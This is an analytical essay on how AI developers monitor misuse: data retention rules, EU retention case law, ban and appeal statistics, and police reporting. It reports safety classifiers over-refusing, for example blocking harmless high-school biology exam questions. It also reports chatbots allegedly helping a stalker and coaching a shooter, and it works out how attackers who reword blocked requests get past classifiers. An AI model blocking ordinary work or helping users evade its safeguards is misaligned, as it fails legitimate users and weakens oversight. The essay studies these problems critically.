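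Customers must also now staff the queue of alerts themselves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams at regulated firms. A bank already has people for this, but a laboratory with nine employees probably doesn't.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether either system catches as much misuse as ordinary storage, since neither company has published a comparison or an independent audit. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible and thinks the difficulty is verifying it. Gogia adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. An attack spread across several customers might be especially hard to spot if each holds its own logs, and neither company has explained how its software would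 link the activity across them.

### What Anthropic could have done in June

The later designs show that a milder system could be built, but they don't show that one was ready when Fable 5 came out. Some of the components existed, since Apple, Google and Meta were running AI services on hardware meant to keep users' data from the company before either developer announced its system. Those services protect a conversation while a model processes it, but looking for attacks over several weeks is an additional problem. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, calls the field "an open area of exploration" in *Improving Safety with Privacy* and lists appeals and software updates among the challenges. Anthropic announced its replacement twelve weeks after the rule, and three months later most customers still didn't have it.

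Anthropic also had the simpler option of exempting customers it had good reason to trust, which needed no new technology. It did so in September. Eligible businesses can now use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready, and the real-time classifiers still check every request. Anthropic made this change before the replacement existed, which suggests that storing a large bank's conversations, for example, was not essential in August either.

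Anthropic could answer that it needed the summer to find out which customers were safe to exempt, and that it reserves the right to withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because credential theft was one of Anthropic's own reasons for storing content, and a trustworthy customer's credentials can be stolen as easily as a suspicious one's. Either Anthropic considers that danger tolerable for a few months, or it is taking a risk it thinks is too high. The first seems more likely, and it implies that the June rule covered more customers than necessary.

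Anthropic also chose when to release the model. Unlike a government facing an epidemic, it could have waited while it looked for a gentler response. In Anthropic's defence, customers lost nothing they already had, because they could keep using older models without storage. This makes the rule much less severe than one imposed on people who had no alternative, although a firm whose competitors switched to Fable may not have felt that it had one.

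### The June rule under each standard

The rule would immediately pass rational-basis review, which requires only a conceivable reason. Anthropic had actually relied on the danger of attacks spread over many requests, and OpenAI shares that concern.

The rule would probably pass intermediate scrutiny too, because storage is substantially related to detection and that test does not require the least restrictive means. A judge might still ask why Anthropic treated a bank with its own security department like any other account. The rule would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny, because exempting trusted customers was a less restrictive option.

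The result is more mixed under proportionality. Storing the conversations of customers Anthropic knew little about was defensible in June, when nothing else could connect their requests over time. Storing those of well-known businesses was defensible only if Anthropic could show that the exemption it granted in September would have been dangerous earlier. Anthropic should also have set a deadline for reviewing the rule. The ladder of graded standards would lead to a similar result, because it requires a time limit and documented evidence of benefit for storage on that scale. Anthropic had the time limit, but its published evidence that misuse is common is stronger than its evidence that storing business data for a month stops it.

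Alexy's weight formula suggests how much detection a developer could give up for privacy. In the earlier table, storing everyone's prompts against a grave threat (4) produced a tie, 2 to 2, when the intrusion was moderate and the evidence plausible. If storage by the customer reduces the intrusion to light (1), safety still scores 2 and outweighs privacy. Even if the evidence that the new system works were rated only 1/4, safety would score 1 and the result would again be a tie. The milder design could therefore be considerably less reliable and still be no harder to justify. These ratings are only illustrative, but they show why a developer should not dismiss an alternative merely because it detects less, even though only alternatives that work as well count at the necessity stage.

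### Blanket retention in the EU's top court

The EU's Court of Justice has considered a similar problem with telephone and internet records for more than a decade. A 2006 directive made telecoms companies record whom everyone contacted, when and from where, and keep the records for between six months and two years for police to use against serious crime. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck the directive down. It accepted that the records were useful, but found that they revealed a great deal about people's lives and that keeping them might give people "the feeling that their private lives are the subject of constant surveillance".

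The directive failed the necessity test because it covered practically the whole European population, including people with no connection to any crime. It also made no exception for communications under professional secrecy and did not require a court or independent body to approve access in advance.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court held that a government may order general retention if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, but only for a limited time and subject to independent review. To fight serious crime, it must generally target particular groups or places, or order companies to preserve records once there is a suspicion. The rules for retaining internet addresses are looser.

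A short storage period is not enough to justify a blanket data retention rule. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a German law that required providers to keep location data for only four weeks and other traffic data for ten.

Read literally, Anthropic's rule is worse than these laws. It covered every user of the model, required data to be kept for about as long as the German law required for location data, and included content. In 2014 the court found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it did not allow access to content.

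But the analogy is limited. A telephone company carries messages between other people, whereas an AI model is one side of the conversation and has to read the user's words to reply. Almost everyone needs a telephone, but Anthropic's business customers could stay on an older model. The telecoms records were for the police, while Anthropic stores conversations mainly to find misuse of its own service. The court was also reviewing laws made by governments, so its reasoning can apply to a private developer at most indirectly, for instance through the balancing that the GDPR requires.

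The court's treatment of alternatives applies more readily to developers. Exempting trusted customers is one form of targeted retention. Another would be to start storing an account's conversations only once a classifier flags it. Anthropic would have a good objection to this second option, because an attacker who splits the work into innocent-looking requests may never be flagged.

The 2020 ruling also dealt with software that analyses everyone's traffic data to find terrorists. It required a person to examine each positive result individually before the authorities act against anyone. An OpenAI employee who knows only that an alert is biological and severe could hardly do that unless the customer agreed to share the text.

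In a second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment (2024), about copyright enforcement in France, the court allowed companies to keep everyone's internet addresses, even to combat minor offences, if they store the addresses so strictly apart from other data that nobody can assemble a detailed picture of a person's life. The way a company stores information can therefore make keeping it less intrusive. This supports the new designs if the separation is as strict as the developers promise.

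### Watching groups instead of individuals

Some monitoring does not need to single anyone out. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for this. Claude first writes a short description of each conversation, such as a request for help with a broken website. Software groups similar descriptions, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. Clio discards groups with too few users, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for details that might identify someone. An analyst might then see that people often ask about cattle viruses, without seeing the laboratory's questions. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

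Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The network broke the company's rules through a pattern across conversations, none of which broke them individually. Anthropic later made much the same argument for 30-day storage. Clio also showed that other classifiers had wrongly flagged job-seekers who wanted advice on their own résumés and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat.

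Clio could not have replaced the June rule. It has to process conversations before it can summarise them, and Anthropic excluded organisations with zero retention from it. Its minimum group size, which protects the laboratory, would also hide a lone attacker. To remove the spam network, Anthropic had to trace the pattern back to particular accounts, so the monitoring was no longer anonymous.

Clio may be more useful for checking the rest of a monitoring programme. A developer could use a tool like this to find and publish what share of its biology flags came from ordinary laboratory work. The developer could also measure whether people had stopped asking about sensitive subjects, which would help answer the question the Wikipedia and Google studies leave open.

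### Consumers still have their conversations stored

Anthropic says it developed its milder terms with more than 100 organisations, and that its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank classed as globally systemically important. Anthropic badly wanted these customers' business, and private users have no comparable influence. Neither new system covers ordinary Claude or ChatGPT subscriptions, and zero retention does not apply even to the expensive Claude Max plan unless Anthropic specifically agrees.

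Developers have reasons to treat large businesses and private users differently. A developer usually knows who a large business is, and the business has staff who can investigate an alert. Sending a private user an alert about their own conversations would achieve nothing if the user were the attacker. This is an objection to Anthropic's design, but OpenAI's might work for consumers, because OpenAI would still learn the category and severity of an alert. The leader of OpenAI's private computing project has spoken of "private intelligence for everyone".

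Consumer conversations are at least as private as a company's, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Developers also store them for reasons other than safety. Users like to return to old chats, and OpenAI trains its models on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. Each of these purposes needs its own justification. The danger of bioweapons may justify keeping a conversation for a month, but it does not justify using it as training data.

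If the vaccine laboratory's staff use ordinary subscriptions, the developer keeps their unpublished research on its servers under the same terms as any other private user's data. Some of the largest American banks helped to change those terms for themselves.

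## Account bans: wrongful bans, milder restrictions and appeals

The vaccine laboratory could probably tolerate 30 days of storage, but a ban would stop its work. How often a developer bans harmless customers depends on how good its detectors and reviewers are, and even more on how few of its users are dangerous.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious harm. A detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 planners and about 100,000 harmless people, and the share of flags that are right is

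$$\frac{90}{90 + 100{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}100}$$

These numbers are invented. Catching more planners would hardly change the result. Even if the detector caught all 100, only one flag in 1,000 would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in a million.

Human review makes it much more likely that a banned user is a planner. If reviewers clear 99% of the harmless users and recognise 90% of the planners, they ban about 1,000 harmless users and 81 planners, so about one banned user in 13 is a planner. If they clear 99.9% of the harmless users, they still ban about 100 harmless users and the same 81 planners. At ten minutes a case, the review would take about eight people a full year.

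Reviewers who see only the flagged exchange may make the same mistake as the software, because they are judging the same text. They do better with new information, such as earlier conversations, the laboratory's published papers or its answer when asked what it is working on.

Even if only one in 1,100 people the detector flags is planning a mass killing, banning all of them seems defensible, provided that the ban would stop the planner and nothing milder would work nearly as well. OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge suspect did not stop the attack.

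### Eleven million bans

For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. In January, Anthropic (2026) had reported far lower figures for July to December 2025.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
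| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no explanation alongside the figures. Its systems may have made more mistakes, its appeals staff may have become better at spotting them, or the mix of bans may have changed.

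The true error rate could be very different from either percentage, because Anthropic received only about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans. A spammer with a thousand accounts will replace the lost ones without appealing, but a wrongly banned student may also decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble. If every unappealed ban was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned roughly 42,000 accounts in six months. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number was about 1.2 million. Both estimates assume that Anthropic answered every appeal and decided it correctly, although some users complain of waiting months for a reply.

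The totals also mix very different offences. Anthropic's reports from February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) describe the bans as enforcement of its usage policy. The two reports from 2026 also mention breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use Claude. Somebody who used Claude from an unsupported country may have deserved the ban without being dangerous. Because Anthropic does not break down the total by reason, nobody outside the company can tell how many of these bans were for suspected weapons work.

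Anthropic could get a much better estimate of its error rate from the kind of sample audit that the Oversight Board asked Meta to do, with independent reviewers also examining bans that nobody appealed. If they found 30 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, the error rate would be about 3%, give or take a percentage point. The reviewers would miss some mistakes that only the user could explain, but the estimate wouldn't depend on who appealed.

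Anthropic nonetheless discloses more than its main competitors. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for the first half of 2026 on government requests for user data and on its 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. It gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals, as the campaign site No AI Lockout also notes in *Public Data. Public Sources*. OpenAI publishes separate spreadsheets for the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions, so those figures include people who never lost access. For the first half of 2025, Google reported to the EU on Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not on its chatbot, Gemini.

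Large online platforms overturn a much larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), they reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that European users appealed. The rate varies widely with the kind of decision. Maynard calculated in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that in the second half of 2025 YouTube reversed under 10% and the online shop SHEIN more than 93%. Many of these disputes concerned posts or product listings rather than account bans, so Anthropic's lower rate doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes.

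Maynard's figures on outside appeals are more useful. Independent dispute bodies ruled against the platforms in about 85% of the 7,770 cases they decided in that half-year. Very few users took their complaints that far, and those who did presumably had unusually strong cases. Still, these bodies found thousands of platform decisions worth reversing, which is a good reason not to let a developer's own staff make the final decision on a ban.

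### An appeal that restored the wrong account

The lawsuit over an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account shows how an appeal can also be wrongly granted. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed on behalf of the man's former girlfriend, gives the fullest version of the story. Its claims are allegations. Her lawyers wrote it without access to his chat logs, relying mainly on documents he had sent her and emails to OpenAI that he had copied to her.

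Her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, came to believe after months of using ChatGPT that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. He used ChatGPT to write reports about her that imitated psychological assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and professional contacts.

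On 28 August 2025, OpenAI told him that it was closing his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed immediately. OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day, saying that it had carefully reviewed the account and would consider no further requests. The next day it restored his access, apologised and wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account.

His paid subscription did not return at once, so he complained to OpenAI's safety team and included a link to one of the reports, which gave his former girlfriend's full name. The team replied with advice on logging in. He then wrote that it was a matter of "life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast he had no time to read them.

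In November the woman reported him to OpenAI herself and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she never heard from the company again. He threatened her in voicemails and text messages over the following weeks. In January 2026 the police arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. On 8 April it released him and dismissed the charges because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026).

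The woman sued OpenAI the next day. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, but the woman said she had described it to the company five months earlier. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, Bloomberg reported.

What the OpenAI reviewer should have noticed in August is less clear. Her lawyers emphasise two of the man's conversation titles, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But they know these titles from a screenshot he sent around 25 September, four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so the reviewer may never have seen them. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, Eugene Volokh guesses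 that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus. Anyone who judged him by that title could have mistaken a medical theory for a violent plan, much as a classifier can mistake a vaccine laboratory's work for a threat.

The reviewer may have been right that he was not working on a weapon. That would have justified withdrawing the accusation, but OpenAI still had to decide whether to restore the account unconditionally. It could have kept a note of the flag, restored access with limits, and reviewed the account again when he sent the report naming his former girlfriend. OpenAI gave him no reasons for the ban or for reversing it, and her lawyers argue that he took the reversal as proof that he and ChatGPT had been right.

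The woman had no part in the man's August appeal to OpenAI. A company that hears only from the banned user during an appeal will tend to overlook the people that user might harm. OpenAI should therefore have reopened the case after her report in November.

The court order had the opposite fault. The man was not a party to the lawsuit and had no opportunity to defend himself. OpenAI's lawyers objected that cutting him off from ChatGPT entirely might violate his right to free speech. Volokh shares this concern, but notes that OpenAI would raise no such constitutional problem by deciding to ban him itself. American law therefore protected him more from a judge's order than from the company's decision, even though the company could act with less evidence.

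### Sixty accounts at once

On 17 April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Anthropic's notice mentioned a breach of the usage policy without identifying the rule, and Belo could appeal only through a Google Form. Employees lost their conversation histories and the links between Claude and their other tools. A Belo executive, Pato Molina, complained in a public post that went viral. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was that the suspension had been a false positive.

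Fifteen hours is a fast correction, but it is unclear whether Belo would have got one without the publicity. An unconfirmed post by alpinisme, in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, described a similar ban at an agricultural technology company with about 70 users. Employees received emails that looked like individual suspensions and realised only on the company's internal chat that everybody had received one. A day and a half later they were still waiting for an answer. They wondered whether someone's question about fertiliser had caused the ban. The vaccine laboratory would have to guess at the reason in the same way.

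The firm also had a separate account for running Claude inside its own software, which kept working and produced a renewal bill. The ban therefore left the company a way to keep using Claude even if Anthropic thought it was dangerous, and Anthropic had little reason to lock out 70 people if it didn't think so.

A ban on a whole company can be justified when the company itself is the problem, such as a front for a spyware vendor. When the suspicion concerns one employee, the developer can suspend that employee's account and ask the company to investigate. Closing all of a company's accounts whenever a detector flags one employee would put large companies at high risk of a wrongful ban. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of people, as in the earlier example, and the errors were independent, a firm of 70 would have about a 7% chance of losing all its accounts, and a firm of 1,000 about a 63%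 chance. It is unclear how much evidence Anthropic requires before it suspends an organisation, and business customers have good reason to ask.

### Warnings, refusals and weaker models

If the developer in the base-rate example switched flagged users to a weaker model, the 100,000 harmless people would get some worse answers but keep their accounts. The 90 planners would also lose the strongest model's help, at least with the requests that the classifier caught.

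According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company switches flagged virology questions from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, and flagged hacking requests from either model to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no answer. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses when a question is flagged, and the user can reword it.

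An attacker whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. If a classifier catches 90% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The developer therefore has to keep track of repeated flags, and at some point a ban becomes reasonable.

But repeated flags are weak evidence when the classifier makes the same mistake every time. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that in an independent test in June, Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions. They blocked all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or economic statistics. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120. The test was small, but it shows that a biology student could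 have collected 15 flags in an afternoon by doing homework. A rule that closed accounts after a fixed number of flags would have banned that student but not a philosophy student with the same intentions.

Anthropic has since loosened these safeguards, cutting biology-related switches by 85% in August. If that cut applied evenly to the exam questions, the classifiers would still have blocked six or seven of the 120. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his customers had been trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

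These percentages measure how much interventions fell, but not what share of harmless requests the classifiers still block or how many additional dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic evidently has at least some of this information and could publish it. It charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before any answer appears, but not for those that its cybersecurity classifiers block at that stage. The company explains that its false positive rates are lowest in the categories it charges for, so it must have measured and compared them.

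Verified access deals with the people who trigger the classifiers most often. Once Anthropic confirms that a laboratory does legitimate research, the laboratory's virology questions are no longer much reason for suspicion. But the life sciences programme is for organisations, so it does little for students or independent researchers. It can also admit the wrong people, since someone planning harm may work at a respectable institute. Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" but does not say what they are, and users can hardly correct a bad signal without knowing it exists.

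Warnings burden users even less, and how a user responds is useful evidence. A user who didn't know the rule will often stop or explain, while one who keeps rephrasing the same dangerous request looks more suspicious. But a warning also alerts someone who really is planning harm that the developer has noticed. Refusals and bans do the same, so this objection is strongest when the developer or the police would learn more by monitoring the user without alerting them.

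A short suspension, like the two-day credential check suggested for the laboratory, suits cases where the danger might be immediate but the evidence is weak.

### What each standard would require before a ban

Under rational-basis review, a single flag would be enough to justify a ban, even though only one flag in 1,100 is right, and neither Belo nor the agricultural firm would have much chance of winning an appeal. This standard has an advantage in the California case, because an appeals reviewer who deferred to the original ban would have kept the man locked out. But the same reviewer would also have upheld nearly every mistaken ban.

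Automatic bans based on such a detector would probably fail intermediate scrutiny, because they would burden far more harmless users than necessary. Bans after a proper human review would be more likely to pass, even if the developer had not tried a weaker model first.

The graded standards require facts that make a serious violation likely. If "likely" means more than 50% probable, reviewers in the example would have to clear more than 99.9% of the harmless users whom the detector flagged. They could seldom do that just by rereading the flagged conversations, so they would usually need additional facts, such as forged credentials or a named target.

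Under proportionality, the developer would also have to rule out milder options. If it locked out a company's employees, it would have to do this for each one, unless the company itself was the threat. But the developer would not have to be sure before it acted. A one-in-13 chance that someone is planning an attack is a good reason to suspend the account for two days but a poor reason to close it permanently. Permanently banning someone on that evidence would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny too.

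These tests also bear on whether to restore an account, because protecting other people remains a legitimate aim. By November 2025, a named woman had reported to OpenAI that one of its users was stalking her and had offered further documents. OpenAI would have had to check her story, since an angry former partner could invent one. But the user had already sent the company a link to one of the reports about her. If the rest of the complaint is accurate, a ban at that point would probably have passed every test.

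## Reporting users to the police

Banning a dangerous user keeps them off one service but doesn't stop them from hurting anyone. Reporting them to the police might, because the police can question people, search their homes and arrest them. But the police can also do this to someone who only wrote something alarming. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) begins with two cases that show this dilemma: OpenAI did not report a user who later killed eight people, and Anthropic reported a user who, as far as anyone knows, had only written threats.

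### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time.

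Earlier that month the user had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Once the killer's name was public, OpenAI found that the killer had used ChatGPT despite the ban, through a second account that the company's system for catching banned users had missed.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister warned that the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't change its practices. The company's position became harder to defend in September 2026, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack and that OpenAI employees had known about those conversations months earlier. It is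 unclear how much of this was available to the reviewers in June 2025 and how much came from the second account.

### The Florida arrest

Early on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office immediately. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) relays these details from the arrest report. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its employees judged the threat credible, and the company alerted the authorities.

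Deputies arrested her at home. She was charged with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and the charge was still pending when news outlets reported the case in early October. The sheriff said she had described using Claude like a "diary". Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article that counts hers as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

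Nobody can know whether the arrest prevented a shooting, but the reviewers had a named target, a stated time and a claim to own a weapon. The user hadn't carried out her first threat by the time she wrote again, which was some evidence that she was venting, though her mention of a new gun made the second message more worrying. Anthropic could not check whether the gun existed, and closing her account would not have taken it away. The report seems justified on these facts under any of the standards.

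Whether the state should punish her for the messages is a separate question. Cheon and colleagues point out that some laws against threats apply only if the threat reached another person or another person could have seen it. Writing in a paper diary does not count as threatening a sheriff. A prosecutor could reply that Anthropic's employees can read conversations with Claude, but the woman apparently didn't realise this.

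### How OpenAI loosened its criteria

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI said it "may" refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It added that it was not referring self-harm cases.

By February 2026 OpenAI had relaxed the test. O'Leary explained that a user could pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts had begun to help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive its automated systems are.

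OpenAI repeated the flexible criteria in its notice of 28 April. This notice is firmer than the August one because it states that the company does notify the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

The new version puts less weight on the word "imminent". If a user has mentioned no target, weapon or date, a reviewer has to judge from tone and past behaviour whether violence is close. This may catch someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it also makes the decision depend more on predicting what people might do. Cheon and colleagues worry about this, and people who write crime fiction or vent about an employer would have reason to worry too.

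According to the letter, the work with outside experts began "several months" earlier, which puts it before the attack. OpenAI had a good reason at that point to re-examine people it had recently banned for violence but not reported. The letter mentions no such review. Reviewing those cases would have taken some effort, but far less than finding new suspects among hundreds of millions of users, because OpenAI's reviewers had already identified these people.

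### The emergency exception in American law

The Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, generally stops the providers it covers from disclosing what their users write. The exception described earlier, for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, allows a good-faith report but does not require one. Under this law, OpenAI did not have to make a report in June 2025, and Anthropic could have ignored the threats in Florida.

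Another exception covers communications that a provider came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A developer that scans every conversation for signs of violence would have trouble arguing that it found such communications inadvertently.

Congress passed the Act in 1986, and whether it covers chatbots is unsettled. An email company carries messages between people, whereas an AI developer runs the system that the user is writing to. If the Act doesn't apply, its restrictions don't either, and the developer has more freedom to report people. The developer's own published policy may then be the main limit on what it tells the police.

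### Eight conditions for a report

Cheon and colleagues ask under what conditions such a report is justified and whether companies' policies meet them. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that passing it on violates their privacy if it breaks those norms. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss a test result with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

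One paper follows a conversation through five stages: the user writes it, software flags it, an employee reads it, the company sends it to the police, and prosecutors may use it in court. At each stage, somebody new sees the text or uses it for a new purpose, so each stage needs its own justification. The paper's baseline is that a developer should use a conversation only to answer the user. It accepts detection and review to prevent abuse if the company discloses how these work, but a report to the police must meet strict conditions, and the company must show that it has met them. The paper acknowledges that this baseline is a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect.

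The conditions are based on a comparison of chatbot conversations with counselling, online posts and email. They draw mainly on three sets of American rules about breaking confidentiality to prevent harm: the federal health privacy rule (HIPAA), the emergency exception for stored communications, and California's rules for psychotherapists. "Required" conditions have no exceptions. A company must meet "presumptive" conditions unless a narrow exception it published in advance applies. "Recommended" conditions give users extra protection.

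| Condition | Strength | What the six companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits reports to such harm |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits reports to imminent risks |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| A person decides, using facts from the conversation, and the company publishes which facts matter | Required | Only OpenAI says that people decide; no company publishes the facts |
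| A suitable recipient, which for self-harm means crisis services | Recommended | Only OpenAI limits police reports to risks to others |
| Only the necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft says it limits the amount |
| Separate control over using the conversation to punish the user | Recommended | Not assessed, because this is up to the state |
| Notice to users | Required in advance; recommended after a report | Only OpenAI describes both its procedure and its criteria; no company promises notice afterwards |

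Imminence is the most debatable entry. All three sets of rules require it in some form, which would normally have made it a firm requirement here. It is presumptive instead, because a strict rule would miss someone who describes buying a weapon and scouting a location but never mentions a date. The company can report a user even if the target or timing is unclear, provided that the conversation shows the means and preparations in concrete terms and a human reviewer confirms both an intention to attack and a realistic possibility of carrying it out. This exception is much narrower than OpenAI's criteria, which can apply when a user has discussed neither the means nor the target.

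The condition on severity may be too strict, since a risk to property alone would never justify a report. If the vaccine laboratory's staff had written that they would release the virus on a particular farm on a particular date, the developer could not report them if only the cattle were in danger. Few people would accept that, and a company could reasonably make an exception for large-scale destruction.

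The proposed condition on punishment would matter most in Florida. It would require a judge to approve any use of a reported conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself, while prosecutors could use it as evidence of other crimes in the ordinary way. The judge could ask whether the report was proper and whether the user had done anything beyond writing. The idea comes from a federal law that keeps records of addiction treatment out of criminal cases against the patient unless a court or the patient agrees. If Florida had such a rule, Anthropic could have sent the same warning and deputies could have gone to the woman's home, but a judge would have had to decide whether her messages alone could support a charge.

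### What the companies tell users

In October 2026 the team collected privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and similar documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and analysed 27 of them. Three authors judged each company on eight points, making 48 judgments. All three agreed on 41, and a two-to-one majority decided the rest. The team cautions that the three followed the same guidelines, so their agreement shows only that they applied those guidelines consistently.

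OpenAI came out best, but that result depends on whether its April notice or its privacy policy takes precedence. The notice refers to imminent and credible violence. The privacy policy, updated in September, also allows OpenAI to share conversations with governments to protect its rights or property, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has violated its terms. The study gave the specific notice precedence over the general policy. If the policy takes precedence instead, no company limits its reports to serious or imminent danger. OpenAI could settle the matter by stating in its privacy policy that the notice governs police reports.

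The other companies give themselves even more discretion. Microsoft says it may report crimes against itself, its employees or its customers. Anthropic's privacy policy covers serious harm to any person or to property. Google and xAI say only that they may disclose information, and don't mention the police. In the Florida case, the published provisions that cover Anthropic's own reports did not require it to find that the danger was imminent. In reporting the arrest, Dellinger suggested that the case had met Anthropic's exception for emergencies involving "imminent physical harm or death", but that exception is part of its policy on government requests, and nobody had requested the woman's messages.

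No company published which facts decide whether it reports a user, such as whether the user has named a target or obtained a weapon. Five of the six promise, with exceptions, to tell users when a government asks for their data, but none promises to tell users when it has reported them on its own initiative. Cheon and colleagues would let the company wait to tell the user until the danger has passed, because an immediate notice could warn an attacker.

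The proposal is only that developers publish the factors and exceptions that decide whether they report a user, and they could keep their detection software secret. A developer could still object that this would teach attackers what to leave out. But OpenAI has already announced that it may report users who don't mention a target, means or timing, so explaining what else its reviewers look for would reveal little more.

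Public documents can't show how companies actually behave. OpenAI refers to unreleased "structured criteria" for assessing risk, which may be stricter than its public statements. Google, Microsoft and Meta's documents on police requests cover each company as a whole rather than its chatbot specifically. The study shows that users cannot find out the rules, which is a serious fault at the legality stage of a proportionality test, but it does not show that companies report the wrong people.

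### The June 2025 decision without hindsight

Judging OpenAI's decision fairly means considering only what its reviewers knew at the time, not the attack, the second account or anything journalists found later. The reviewers had seen conversations about gun violence but, according to OpenAI, no evidence of a credible and imminent plan.

A reviewer applying rational-basis review would immediately uphold the decision not to report the user, because the user might have been writing fiction or venting, and a police visit to an innocent person can do serious harm. But the reviewer would have upheld a report just as readily, because it is easy to imagine that a person who talks about gun violence is planning some. The standard therefore wouldn't help a reviewer choose between the two.

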